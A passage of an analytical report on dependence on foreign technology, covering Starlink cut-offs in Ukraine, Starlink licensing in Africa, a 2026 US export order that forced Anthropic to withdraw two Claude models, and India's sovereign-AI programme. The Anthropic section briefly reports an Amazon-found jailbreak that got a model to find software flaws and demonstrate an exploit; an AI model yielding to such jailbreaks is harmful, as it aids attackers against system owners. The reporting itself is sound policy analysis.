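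Starlink satellites don't stay over one place, so software has to keep assigning them to patches of ground. SpaceX's internal map divides its coverage into hexagonal cells, and the company can stop serving a cell, deactivate a single terminal, or disconnect terminals that move faster than a set speed. If a foreign phone company abandoned a country, the government could seize its masts and cables and try to restart them. A country that lost Starlink would keep only the terminals, which don't work without the satellites.

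A mistake by a single operator can also affect everyone. On 24 July 2025 a software problem inside SpaceX took Starlink down worldwide for several hours. A Ukrainian commander reported that it was down across the entire front and came back about two and a half hours later.

### Musk's order in 2022

Two days after Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, the Ukrainian minister Mykhailo Fedorov asked Elon Musk on Twitter for Starlink terminals. Musk replied within ten hours that the service was active. Ukraine had moved state data to the cloud and used Starlink to reach it. Vadym Prystaiko, then Ukraine's ambassador to Britain, later said, "The whole state was preserved." Soldiers used the terminals to talk to commanders, send video from drones and aim artillery.

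That September, Ukraine was retaking territory in the south. Three people familiar with the events told Reuters that Musk ordered a senior engineer to cut coverage in areas including Kherson, and that staff deactivated at least a hundred terminals. Drones watching Russian forces lost their connection, and artillery units struggled to hit targets. A Ukrainian military official and an adviser to the armed forces said troops failed to surround a Russian position at Beryslav as a result. Ukraine later retook Beryslav and the city of Kherson despite the outage.

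The Ukrainian troops had no warning of the Starlink outage and couldn't tell whether it was a fault, sabotage or something else. Ukrainian officials called the Pentagon, which could explain little. One signals specialist remembered the outage lasting several hours, while a drone expert elsewhere in the south remembered several days.

The outage itself is well supported because people at the front and people familiar with the order described it separately. The evidence that Musk ordered the outage comes from three unnamed people. SpaceX called the report "inaccurate" without identifying an error, and referred to an earlier statement that it was fully committed to serving Ukraine. Musk did not respond, but had written on X in March 2025, "We would never do such a thing."

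Musk's motive is less certain, but the three people believed he feared Russia would respond to Ukrainian advances with nuclear weapons. Some senior American officials shared that fear and had talked to him for weeks, but Reuters does not report that any of them asked him to cut coverage.

Many people confuse this episode with one in Crimea the same month. In a 2023 biography, Walter Isaacson wrote that Musk had disabled coverage there to prevent an attack on Russian ships. Musk answered that Crimea had never had coverage and that he had refused a Ukrainian request to switch it on. Isaacson conceded that his account was flawed. Even in Musk's version, he alone decided whether Ukraine's navy could use the network for an attack. Fortune (2023) reported that Senator Jack Reed and others asked why no government official had made that decision.

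Musk's position has some merit. SpaceX had donated the first terminals, and the Pentagon did not contract with it for coverage in Ukraine until mid-2023. A company that gives away a civilian service can reasonably refuse to let an army attack with it, particularly if its chief executive fears a nuclear war. Withdrawing the service without warning from soldiers already advancing with it is much harder to defend.

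### The dispute of October 2026

One might have expected the Pentagon's contract for Ukraine, which the research firm Quilty Space values at $537 million, to limit this discretion. Ukraine also uses Starshield, a military-grade service that the US government buys from SpaceX and that runs on the same satellites as Starlink.

Senior members of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee (2026) wrote to Musk that restrictions on both services had disrupted Ukraine's communications between 13 and 24 October 2026. *Elon Musk says Ukraine broke Starlink rules with drone strikes* (Silverman, 2026) reports that terminals could not work above 100 miles an hour and that Ukrainian officials had received no warning. With this cap in place, an interceptor drone lost its connection before it was going fast enough to catch Russian drones with jet engines. Russia launched nearly 4,000 aerial attacks in those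 eleven days. The senators did not estimate how many got through because of the cap, but asked SpaceX to preserve any records of failed interceptions.

Musk first said that limits on Starshield were up to the US military and ultimately the president. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then suggested that SpaceX could impose them under its terms of service, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio also said the decision was SpaceX's. ABC News' *Ukraine disputes Musk's claim that its military violated Starlink's terms of service* (2026) adds that President Trump denied making the decision, while Vice President JD Vance hinted that the White House had coordinated with Musk.

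Press accounts also conflict over who ordered the Starshield slowdown. The Wall Street Journal reported that Musk ordered it after discussing the matter with Trump, though Reuters could not immediately verify this (*Musk ordered slowdown of Starlink service used by Ukraine's military, WSJ reports*, 2026). CBS News' sources gave a similar account (*Musk chose to restrict Ukraine's access to SpaceX satellite network, sources say*). But a letter from Rep. Liccardo's office (2026) cites a Defense News report whose sources traced the order to the White House.

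On 24 October, after the speeds had returned, Musk wrote that Ukraine had used Starlink for "offensive drone strikes to kill people" and that SpaceX had closed the loophole. He had blamed Washington for the previous ten days (Zoria, 2026, *Full speed returned to Ukraine's satellite links on Saturday morning*). He still said that the government controlled any changes to Starshield, according to the Associated Press's *Elon Musk says he cut back Starlink access in Ukraine* (2026).

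Musk's statement establishes that SpaceX restricted the civilian service, but the drones that lost their connections at high speed were using Starshield. It seems more likely that Musk decided to restrict Starshield than that the government ordered it, since two cabinet members said SpaceX could act alone and sources for two news organisations named him. A conversation with Trump beforehand would not make Musk's decision an official order, though it would have given the president a chance to object.

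Ukraine rejects Musk's reason as well. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to President Volodymyr Zelensky, said that civilian Starlink in Ukraine had long ago stopped working on drones flying faster than 70 to 90 kilometres an hour and did not work in Russia at all, so it was useless for medium-range and deep strikes. Those limits don't rule out its use on slower weapons near the front, and in 2025 Ukrainian specialists told Reuters that some bomber drones and sea drones carried Starlink antennas.

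Starlink's terms of use do little to settle which military uses are allowed. Under the terms, Starlink is not intended for "offensive or defensive weaponry", yet Musk said that defensive use was allowed. A strict reading would exclude the interceptors that protect Ukrainian cities. SpaceX can therefore tolerate a use for years and then suddenly enforce its terms against it.

Nayara could take Microsoft's Indian subsidiary to court, but Ukraine had to rely on political pressure because the Starshield contract is between SpaceX and the US government. When the speeds returned, Zelensky thanked members of Congress, the media, the State Department and Trump. But on 12 November, he and the Ukrainian military reported new disruptions to Starshield along the whole front.

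The American government has struggled to get answers even though it is the paying customer. Nine senators from both parties asked the Pentagon's inspector general to investigate, but the office declined and referred them to the Air Force and Space Force, according to Meduza's *Pentagon watchdog declines to investigate Starlink outages in Ukraine* (2026). ABC News' *Pentagon inspector general declines to investigate Starlink disruptions in Ukraine* (2026) reports that the office called the issue a contractual matter. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, wrote to Musk on 20 November that SpaceX had not responded substantively to repeated requests for a briefing. Himes (2026) argued that sharing satellites with Starlink gave SpaceX no right to change Starshield unilaterally, and threatened to withhold support for funding the company's other military systems.

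### What could replace Starlink

In 2025 an analyst at the consultancy Novaspace told Reuters that no existing system could replace Starlink. The nearest rival, the European network OneWeb, had about 650 satellites in low orbit. Amazon had begun launching its own satellites, China was developing several networks, and Taiwan was planning one because officials worried about Musk's business interests in China.

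Even if another satellite company were ready to replace Starlink, an army would have to change its equipment. Ukraine had received more than 50,000 Starlink terminals by April 2025. If it could install 500 of another company's terminals a day, replacing 50,000 would take 100 days, and an interceptor crew cannot wait that long. Poland, which has paid for about half of Ukraine's terminals, uses several satellite systems itself. Its foreign minister, Radosław Sikorski, said that a country at war needs duplicate systems in case one fails, although Polish officials admit that duplication is expensive.

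SpaceX has much to lose if customers stop trusting it. Novaspace estimated that Starlink would bring in $9.8 billion in 2025, about 60 percent of the company's income. A person familiar with Italian President Sergio Mattarella's views said Italy needed more than Musk's word that he couldn't shut the service down. But the risk of losing customers did not prevent the restrictions of October 2026.

### Starlink in Africa

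Starlink launched in Nigeria, its first African country, in 2023, according to WardheerNews' *Starlink's expansion across 30 African countries sparks debate over digital sovereignty* (2026). Anadolu Ajansı's *Starlink Afrika'da 30 pazara ulaştı, bazı ülkeler faaliyetlerine kısıtlama getirdi* (2026) reports that it had about 300,000 subscribers on the continent by June 2026. That is roughly one for every 5,000 people, though a household or a school can share a subscription. Most of Africa therefore depends far less on Starlink than Ukraine's army does.

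Starlink offers considerable benefits to places without cables or masts. Eleanya (2026) reports in *How Starlink’s growth is changing Africa telcos’ playbook* that its downloads are faster than on most traditional fixed broadband. But a standard terminal can cost a few hundred dollars, a large sum in countries where many people struggle to pay for a gigabyte of mobile data.

In August 2026 Airtel and Starlink began connecting ordinary smartphones directly to satellites in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, without a terminal, according to allAfrica's *Uganda* (2026). Customers with compatible phones can send text messages and use WhatsApp wherever the sky is visible. Someone in a village with no mast could message for help, but would have no other network if the service stopped.

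Governments imposed the recent restrictions on Starlink in Africa. Senegal suspended its licence in September 2026, and Cameroon and Mali have also imposed limits. But Equatorial Guinea's vice president let the service start in the summer under a provisional authorisation, before regulators had settled the long-term rules, according to Telecompaper's *Starlink launches satellite internet services in Equatorial Guinea*.

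A licence gives a government the power to remove Starlink but not to keep it running. If SpaceX decided to stop serving a country, the country's regulator could fine the local subsidiary or cancel its licence, but neither would restore service.

### South Africa's ownership rule

South African law requires historically disadvantaged people, chiefly those apartheid excluded from ownership, to hold at least 30 percent of a telecoms operator. Starlink has not met this requirement, which Musk has criticised. The regulator, Icasa, has not rejected Starlink. It had received no licence application from the company as of June 2026, according to *No Starlink licence application in SA yet* (Mzekandaba, 2026).

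In December 2025 the communications minister, Solly Malatsi, directed Icasa to accept "equity equivalents", which let a foreign company invest in approved local programmes, such as training, instead of giving up shares. Icasa replied in May that the law would have to change first, according to *Malatsi backs LEO operators as ICASA calls the shots* (Mawson, 2026). Malatsi argues that South Africans need satellite internet now and shouldn't wait a decade for the country to develop its own.

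Starlink also faces licensing obstacles in South Africa. A satellite operator generally needs separate approvals for its network, services and radio spectrum, according to *ICASA notice sheds light on Starlink's path into SA* (Moyo, 2026). Icasa, the regulator, is issuing no new network licences for now and has pointed companies toward buying existing ones, according to *Icasa's blunt message to Starlink and other satellite operators* (McLeod, 2026).

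The dispute has also raised questions about lobbying. News24 reported that a public affairs firm run by Tony Leon, a former leader of Malatsi's party, had tried to arrange meetings between ministers and clients including Starlink. *Malatsi addresses Starlink lobbying allegations* (Mzekandaba, 2026) reports that the firm and Leon deny any wrongdoing, and that Malatsi says he met several satellite companies to share information rather than discuss licences. In August, SpaceX openly pressed Icasa on the ownership rules at a hearing on spectrum fees, according to *SpaceX breaks cover at Icasa satellite spectrum hearings* (van Rooyen, 2026).

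Schutters (2026) reports in *Starlink still no closer to SA market access* that by October neither a proposed telecoms law nor new regulations had made it easier for Starlink to enter South Africa. On 11 November, McLeod (2026) reported in *Court bid could open the door to Starlink in South Africa* that Sakeliga, a business group, had asked the high court to set aside Icasa's decision on Malatsi's policy and let the regulator accept equity equivalents. Meanwhile, Amazon is preparing to bring its own network, now called Leo, to the country, according to Malinga (2026) in *More satellite services to descend on Africa*.

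Kwet found that South Africa's education department ignored the government's preference for free software. Icasa, by contrast, has upheld the ownership law against a minister's wishes. Much of the harm from the delay falls on people in areas without good internet.

The rule also does little to make South Africa less dependent on SpaceX. Local shareholders with 30 percent of a South African subsidiary would share its profits and vote on its affairs, which equity equivalents would not let them do. But they would have no control over the satellites, and SpaceX could switch off South Africa's cells whoever owned the local company. To guard against that, the country would need a second network with terminals already in place.

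## The June 2026 withdrawal of two Anthropic models

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent an order to Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude AI models, and within hours Anthropic had switched off its two most capable models for every customer worldwide. The United States had never before enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). It is clear who was behind this cut-off, whereas it is still disputed whether Musk or the US government decided to slow Ukraine's satellite links four months later.

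### Three days on, eighteen days off

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners who use it to defend computer systems, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

The order arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time that Friday, in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either model without a government licence, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company told customers the same day, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that it had to "abruptly disable" both models for everyone.

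Many customers use Claude through a cloud run by Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and they lost the models too. Amazon's cloud division said Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for "all users in all regions", according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026).

Access to the models returned in stages. On 26 June the government let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, as Semafor reported in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). On 30 June Anthropic announced that the controls on both models had ended, and it restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day. By then the public had been without Fable 5 for more than 18 days, after using it for three days before the withdrawal.

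### Why a nationality rule became a worldwide shutdown

CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the directive did not order a general shutdown. Anthropic chose to shut the models down for everyone because the order took effect immediately and the company could not reliably verify nationality in real time.

Anthropic could have estimated users' locations from their internet addresses, but this would not have shown whom the order barred. A location check would have admitted a German student in Boston, whom the order barred, and blocked an American on holiday in Berlin, whom it allowed. Even a passport check would have wrongly blocked permanent residents, whom US export rules don't count as foreign.

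Many requests also reach Anthropic through other companies' software, so Anthropic sees the company's account but not the person typing. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned clients that the rule could cover foreign staff who used the models indirectly, through internal tools or automated agents (*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*). An American firm could have broken the rule if one Canadian contractor used such a tool.

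Stanciuc (2026), in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models*, calls the global shutoff "the path of least resistance" for a service that many customers share. Dean Ball, a former White House official, predicted that people would have to prove their citizenship to use Anthropic's latest models. Such checks were possible, since banks routinely check identity documents, but Anthropic could not have set them up on a Friday evening. With a month's notice, it might have kept the models running for verified Americans and cut off only foreigners.

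The shutdown also gave American customers a reason to complain to their own government. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, allows that the shutdown may have served a political purpose. That is speculation, and the technical explanation is enough to account for the shutdown.

### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick used what export lawyers call an "is informed" letter, which confidentially notifies one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Such a letter takes effect without the public consultation that a general rule usually requires. The Commerce Department had previously used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

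An exported chip physically leaves the country, but when somebody abroad uses Fable 5, the model's weights (the trained numbers that make it work) stay on the company's servers, and only a question and an answer cross the border. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains how the government could still call this an export. US rules treat the "release" of controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil as an export to that person's home country. If answering a prompt releases the model's technology, then the company exports that technology to Germany each time a German student in Boston uses Fable 5.

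The essay doubts that it does, because a user never sees the weights, the design or the code. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the Commerce Department also said that remote use of cloud software is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export controls to remote use, which suggests that existing law did not already cover it.

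The government has a serious reply based on distillation, which is training one model on another's answers to huge numbers of questions. A rival can acquire some of a model's abilities this way without access to its weights, and Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing so. But Harvard Law Review finds a close parallel that goes against the government. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that computers run, yet the rules don't treat giving that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

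Rozenshtein suggests a narrower theory, that an individual answer might count as controlled technology if it contained information needed for, say, a cyberattack tool. That would justify blocking some answers, but to justify blocking all of them, the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards couldn't reliably separate out the dangerous ones.

The letter's scope is also hard to reconcile with the rules it cited. One rule covers military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia, but the licence requirement applied to foreigners from every country. Mayer Brown calls that "without precedent".

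Doubts about the order's legality did little to help users abroad, because the order was effective as long as Anthropic obeyed it, and Anthropic obeyed within hours. An American court could have struck the order down, but Congress could respond to any such ruling by passing the remote access bill.

### How serious the security problem was

The government acted after Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing, reported a "jailbreak", a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon's researchers had used it to get the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to demonstrate how an attacker could exploit one. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model and Anthropic had refused, which would make the directive a last resort. Lutnick's letter cited a risk that military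 intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would deploy the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and exposed nothing new. In its tests, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and every model it tried could produce the one demonstration. The company was testing its own product while preparing to sell shares to the public. Still, Fortune (2026) reported on 16 June that many security specialists agreed with the comparison to GPT-5.5, and Freifeld (2026) reported that more than 80 executives and experts had signed a letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

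If that comparison is right, withdrawing Fable 5 gave little protection, since an attacker could use another model. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict the other models.

The US government's fear still had some basis. Anthropic had warned that Fable 5 "could be misused to cause serious damage" without its safeguards (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks*). The company also expects somebody to eventually find a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities. An official who read both warnings and then saw one safeguard fail might reasonably have wanted the model offline while experts checked the rest. That would explain a pause of a few days better than the actual pause of 18 days.

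The government has not shown the public how it weighed the risk. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau that administers export controls, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks". He also said that no other department had reviewed the decision, because the law did not require it, according to S&P Global.

The two sides already distrusted each other. Earlier in the year Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth welcomed the new directive as further proof that the Pentagon had been right. This history doesn't show that the security concern was a pretext, and outsiders have no good way to find out whether it was, because the decision was made in a private letter.

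Anthropic did not dispute that a government should be able to stop a dangerous model. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for that power days before the letter, with decisions based on third-party assessments and safeguards against political favouritism. In its statement of 12 June, the company asked for a process set out in law that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Such a law would probably have given customers more warning and a published reason. But it would still have been an American law, and a hospital in Lagos would have had no say in writing it, just as it had no say in the letter.

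### What Anthropic agreed to

The US lifted the controls conditionally. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity to the US government, and cooperate with it on protocols for these and future models. Lutnick wrote that his department could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

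Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases. The filter also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming, so the settlement slightly inconveniences users everywhere. The company also promised US officials expanded early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, dedicated staff for joint research, and a share of its computing power.

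*Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Lutnick described the two weeks of work as ensuring that Fable had "alignment" with US interests. AI researchers normally use the word for getting a system to do what people intend, or to act on human values. A foreign ministry that uses Claude to draft a trade position might well prefer the researchers' meaning. The changes Anthropic has described all concern cybersecurity, and there is no evidence that the talks altered Fable's answers on trade, law or politics. The talks did show that one government can set conditions for a model used around the world.

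Other governments played a much smaller role. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, but the conditions for Fable's return were a matter between Anthropic and the US government.

Anthropic collects data as well as fees from Fable customers, and it keeps the data for 30 days to study jailbreaks and detect misuse. Because it has promised to report malicious activity, some of what it learns from foreign customers may now reach American officials. That is sensible if the customer is a criminal, but more awkward if the customer is a foreign security agency testing its own networks.

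### What users lost

Anthropic described Fable 5 as "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". That figure probably reflects how many people could have used the model, rather than how many had come to rely on it in three days. Anthropic's other models stayed available, including Opus 4.8, which had been on sale before Fable 5, and competitors' models were unaffected.

People chatting with Claude could replace a withdrawn model by choosing another from a menu, but companies had more to do. Greenberg Traurig advised them to find every program that called the withdrawn models, including any that might have adopted the newest one automatically, and to check contracts, data rules and testing requirements before switching. A hospital that needed two weeks to test a replacement would have gone without the function for that long, but the same testing requirement would have kept it from adopting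 Fable in the three days it was available.

The most detailed public claim of loss comes from Legion, an American company that makes software for lawyers and has Canadian developers working in Canada. It sued the US government on 23 June, saying that it had instantly lost the latest tool at the centre of its development and that the harm was "immediate, irreparable and existential" (Bloomberg's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026)). "Existential" seems too strong, since the product was only three days old when Legion lost it. Legion's better argument is that a company in a fast-moving market can't make up for time lost while competitors keep working, though its competitors had lost Fable too. The controls ended a week after Legion sued.

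There is less evidence of harm outside North America. Kohli (2026) wrote in *The AI Kill Switch, And Why Sovereign AI Just Became Non-Negotiable* that a model that businesses around the world had built their workflows on disappeared overnight. The State of AI similarly describes the models vanishing from corporate systems in finance, healthcare and infrastructure. Both accounts are hard to reconcile with the dates, and the main press and legal reports name no foreign hospital, bank or ministry that had to stop work. The government of Alberta, in Canada, has used Claude since 2025 to find and fix flaws in its computer systems, but it used Opus and Sonnet models, which the directive did not affect.

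Mythos 5 may have been the greater loss, because Anthropic says no other model is as good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and its users were defending computer systems. CEPA, a think tank in Washington, argues that a measure meant to stop attackers hurt defenders. The staged return favoured Americans. On 30 June, four days after more than 100 US organisations became eligible for Mythos 5, Anthropic was still negotiating access for its foreign partners and some American ones.

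The harm was therefore probably small, mostly because of when the order came. The letter required no more notice for a model in use for two years than for one released that Tuesday. If a tax office had rebuilt its work around Fable and retrained its staff, it would have had to test everything again to switch to Opus, and another letter could have forced the withdrawal of Opus too.

### Reactions in India, Senegal and Europe

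India is Anthropic's second-largest market. *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* (Stan, 2026) reports that within two days of the shutdown, some people there proposed a fund of 500 billion rupees (about $5 billion) a year for Indian AI, while others wanted companies to adopt open-source and Chinese models. The American government could not withdraw Chinese open-weight models already on Indian servers, but India would rely on China for new versions.

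In *Fable 5 et Mythos 5*, published on the Senegalese news site Senego, Mohamet (2026) argued that some AI systems have become so strategic that access to them can now depend on nationality. The headline calls this a signal that Africa can no longer ignore. Americans lost access too, but only as a side effect of an order aimed at foreigners, so Mohamet's point holds. The order also went further than earlier cut-offs of office software, which mostly followed from sanctions on particular companies, officials or states. It affected people such as Senegalese students, who had done nothing to prompt it and could do nothing to be exempted.

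Some European lawmakers called the American power a "kill switch" and said the EU needed its own AI. Christakis, who had studied the earlier cases, disagreed. *The Anthropic episode* accepts that the directive may have been misguided or disproportionate, but argues that nobody should read it as a deliberate move against Europe or any other ally. The facts support this view of the motive, since the order applied worldwide and the known dispute was about cybersecurity and Anthropic. But European users still lost access, and a government that wanted to pressure Europe could send a similar letter.

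The episode only partly fits Kwet's theory of an American digital empire. The US government did control what people in other countries could use, but it did so against the wishes of an American company, which lost business. American customers lost access to the models too. Still, an Anthropic spokesperson said during the dispute that the company and the government shared the goal of "making sure the US leads in AI".

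### Whether customers changed suppliers

CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* predicts that controls this strict will encourage foreign buyers to switch and other countries to develop alternatives that may be inferior but are better than nothing. CEPA goes further, saying that Chinese competitors were gaining ground. The incentive to switch is real, but there seems to be no published count of customers who left Anthropic because of the directive, and calls for self-reliance made in the first week are poor evidence of what companies did in the following months.

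The US government could still have restricted access for customers who switched to another American developer. On 26 June, the day Mythos 5 returned to selected American users, OpenAI announced its GPT-5.6 models and released them only to a small group of trusted partners. OpenAI said it had limited the release at the government's request and had told the government who the partners were. It added that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default".

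The wider launch came in July, about two weeks late (Holmberg, 2026, *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*). A late release does less damage than a withdrawal because nobody has built on the model yet. It can still leave foreign companies behind if the first companies to get access are mainly American.

### The rules since June

Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI called its limited release voluntary, in contrast to what happened to Anthropic. The release took place under an executive order that President Trump had signed on 2 June, ten days before the letter to Anthropic. Under the order's framework, developers may give the government up to 30 days' access to a new model before releasing it more widely. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow that path. Developers are likely to volunteer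 after seeing Anthropic lose its best product for 18 days.

No other developer is publicly known to have received an order like Anthropic's. "Is informed" letters are confidential, so a milder order to another developer could go unnoticed, but users would notice if a popular model suddenly became unavailable.

Members of Congress have tried to find out what the policy is. In a letter to Lutnick on 18 June, the Office of Representative Liccardo (2026) wrote that the action appeared to be a significant new use of export controls and raised questions for the whole American AI industry. In July, Rasser (2026) wrote in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the United States still had no trusted, standard process for judging the risks of frontier models and no proportionate remedies when it found a problem. In an August letter, senators gave the administration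 30 days to explain its current approach to limiting access to models and asked it to work with Congress on a public framework in law (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026).

Congress has not passed one. Mayer Brown suggests the Commerce Department could instead publish technical thresholds, so developers would know in advance which models were likely to concern it. Foreign customers could then at least tell whether a model was at risk of withdrawal before building on it.

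## Attempts to own the AI: India and a Māori broadcaster

Three days after Anthropic switched off Fable 5 in June 2026, India's government was planning how to depend less on foreign AI. Kumar's *Govt To Double Down On Indigenous AI Infra Development* cites an Economic Times report that the government had asked NITI Aayog, its policy think tank, to find the gaps in the country's AI strategy. Few countries, if any, can make every part of an AI system. Even the United States imports minerals for its chips. So a government has to choose which parts to own and which to rent, buy or copy.

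### Data, compute, models and rules

In *Sovereign AI*, Singh and Sengupta (2025) divide AI sovereignty into four parts: data, compute, models and normative alignment. Data covers who holds and governs the information that goes into a system. Compute means chips, servers and data centres, and models means control over the trained systems. Normative alignment covers the languages, values and priorities a system reflects, and so the rules it follows.

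A dispute over the Dokdo islands shows why governments care about the fourth part. GPT-4 described the islands as contested between South Korea and Japan, which contradicts the South Korean government's position. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) reports that this description prompted Korean efforts to build national models. Some historians might prefer GPT-4's answer. A government that owns a model can correct foreign assumptions in it, but can also insert its own official positions.

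Singh and Sengupta turn the four parts into a planning model. Each part gets a score from 0 to 1, which rises with spending but by less and less. Control over models, M, also depends on data, D, and compute, C:

M = min{1, 1 − e^(−ax) + θDC}

Here x is spending on models, a is how efficiently that money produces results, and θ is how strongly data and compute reinforce each other. A country that scores 0.8 on data and 0.2 on compute has a DC of 0.16, while one that scores 0.5 on both has 0.25. Under this model, it is therefore better to spend on data and compute together.

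The overall sovereignty score is a weighted average of the four parts, which is a problem because a country can be cut off through whichever part is weakest. With equal weights, a country with full marks for data, models and rules but no computers would score 0.75, although it couldn't run anything. An average is still reasonable for planning a budget.

Singh and Sengupta apply the model to India and find that the country has some control over data, compute and rules, but less over AI models. They warn that India lacks a coordinated way to govern updates. An AI model that starts out under Indian control could gradually come to depend on foreign services as engineers retrain it and connect it to other software.

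### India's chips

India's government launched the IndiaAI Mission in 2024 with a budget of 103.72 billion rupees, a little over $1 billion. By June 2026 the programme had brought in more than 38,000 GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing. Cloud companies run them in India, and the government subsidises their use.

*The fable lesson* (Yadav, 2026) gives the subsidised price as about 65 rupees per chip per hour, against $2.50 to $3 elsewhere. This is a real benefit to a small company, whoever made the chips. At those prices, a start-up that needs 1,000 chips for 30 days would pay about $500,000 instead of at least $1.8 million.

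ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026) reports that by August the government had approved 237 projects for subsidised computing and granted 9.3 million GPU hours. All 38,000 chips together could supply that in about ten days, so these projects can account for only a small part of the capacity, which leaves the rest for other work. Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) suggests that some suppliers will look for customers abroad.

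The same article reports that 14 companies won bids to supply chips from makers including Nvidia, Intel, AMD, Amazon and Google. Singh and Sengupta note that factories in Taiwan and South Korea make most advanced AI chips. The five named makers are all American, so a new US export order could stop India from expanding or replacing its stock. The order would not switch off chips already running in Indian data centres, so India would have more time than Anthropic's customers had.

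India's government is also trying to build a chip industry. On 15 July 2026 the cabinet approved a programme worth 1.27 trillion rupees, about twelve times the IndiaAI Mission's budget, according to Business Today's *Cabinet approves Semicon 2.0 with budget outlay of ₹1.27 lakh crore* (2026). Yadav expects a domestic industry to take many years to build.

Keeping computation at home can also increase emissions. Syed, Silaghi and colleagues (2026), in *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty*, estimate that a cluster of 1,024 chips in India would emit 13,795 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, because so much of the country's electricity comes from coal. The same work in Sweden would produce 412 tonnes. With evaporative cooling, the Indian cluster would also use 22.9 million litres of water a year. These estimates use national averages, so the figures for a particular site could be much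 higher or lower.

Even 38,000 chips are few by international standards. Syed and colleagues report that the Stargate campus planned in the United Arab Emirates would hold 2.5 million Nvidia chips, more than 60 times as many.

### India's models

The Mission has selected 20 proposals for Indian foundation models, which are general models that developers can adapt to many tasks. Twelve are large and eight are small. ANI's *IndiaAI Mission* (2026) reports that they include two from Sarvam AI, with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters, a speech-to-speech model from Gnani.AI and multilingual models from BharatGen. IANS's *IndiaAI Mission releases 2 indigenous AI foundation models* (2026) reports that the Mission released two more in early November. IANS's *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission* (2026) reports that a company called Chariot launched its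 own on November 26 with the Mission's support.

The Mission was already two years old at the time of the June shutdown, so the shutdown did not cause these launches. Its direct effect was the review by NITI Aayog, which could lead to a larger Mission or a new programme. Kumar reports that the next phase is likely to include more data centres inside India.

Sarvam is almost certainly behind the frontier, but parameter counts can't show how far, because they measure a model's size rather than its ability. Yadav, who wants India to keep building language models, says that competing with the world's best would take far more computing power than India has. A fair test would give Sarvam's models and the leading American ones the same tasks in Indian languages, because a model that is weaker at mathematics might still be better at understanding a farmer's dialect.

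This has some precedent in South-East Asia. Yew and colleagues cite evidence that SEA-LION, a model developed by Singapore's government, outperforms leading corporate models on Indonesian languages. Yadav argues that Indian models only need to work well in farming, classrooms and welfare programmes. He says many already do, but offers no test results.

Bhashini, India's AI translation platform, has the narrower purpose of making digital content and services available in Indian languages. A state can use it to translate pension forms without relying on a foreign model. But if the state uses Bhashini to translate citizens' questions for an American model, an order like the one in June could remove that model, and Bhashini would have no answers to translate.

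Public money doesn't make these systems public property either. Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam* reported in June that the government might take a 1 to 2 percent stake in Sarvam in connection with the company's subsidised computing. At the reported valuation of $1.5 billion, the stake would be worth $15 million to $30 million. Such a small stake would give the government little say in how Sarvam treats its users. The government has more influence as a regulator, because Indian courts can enforce orders against Sarvam as an Indian company.

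### Whether the market is India's real strength

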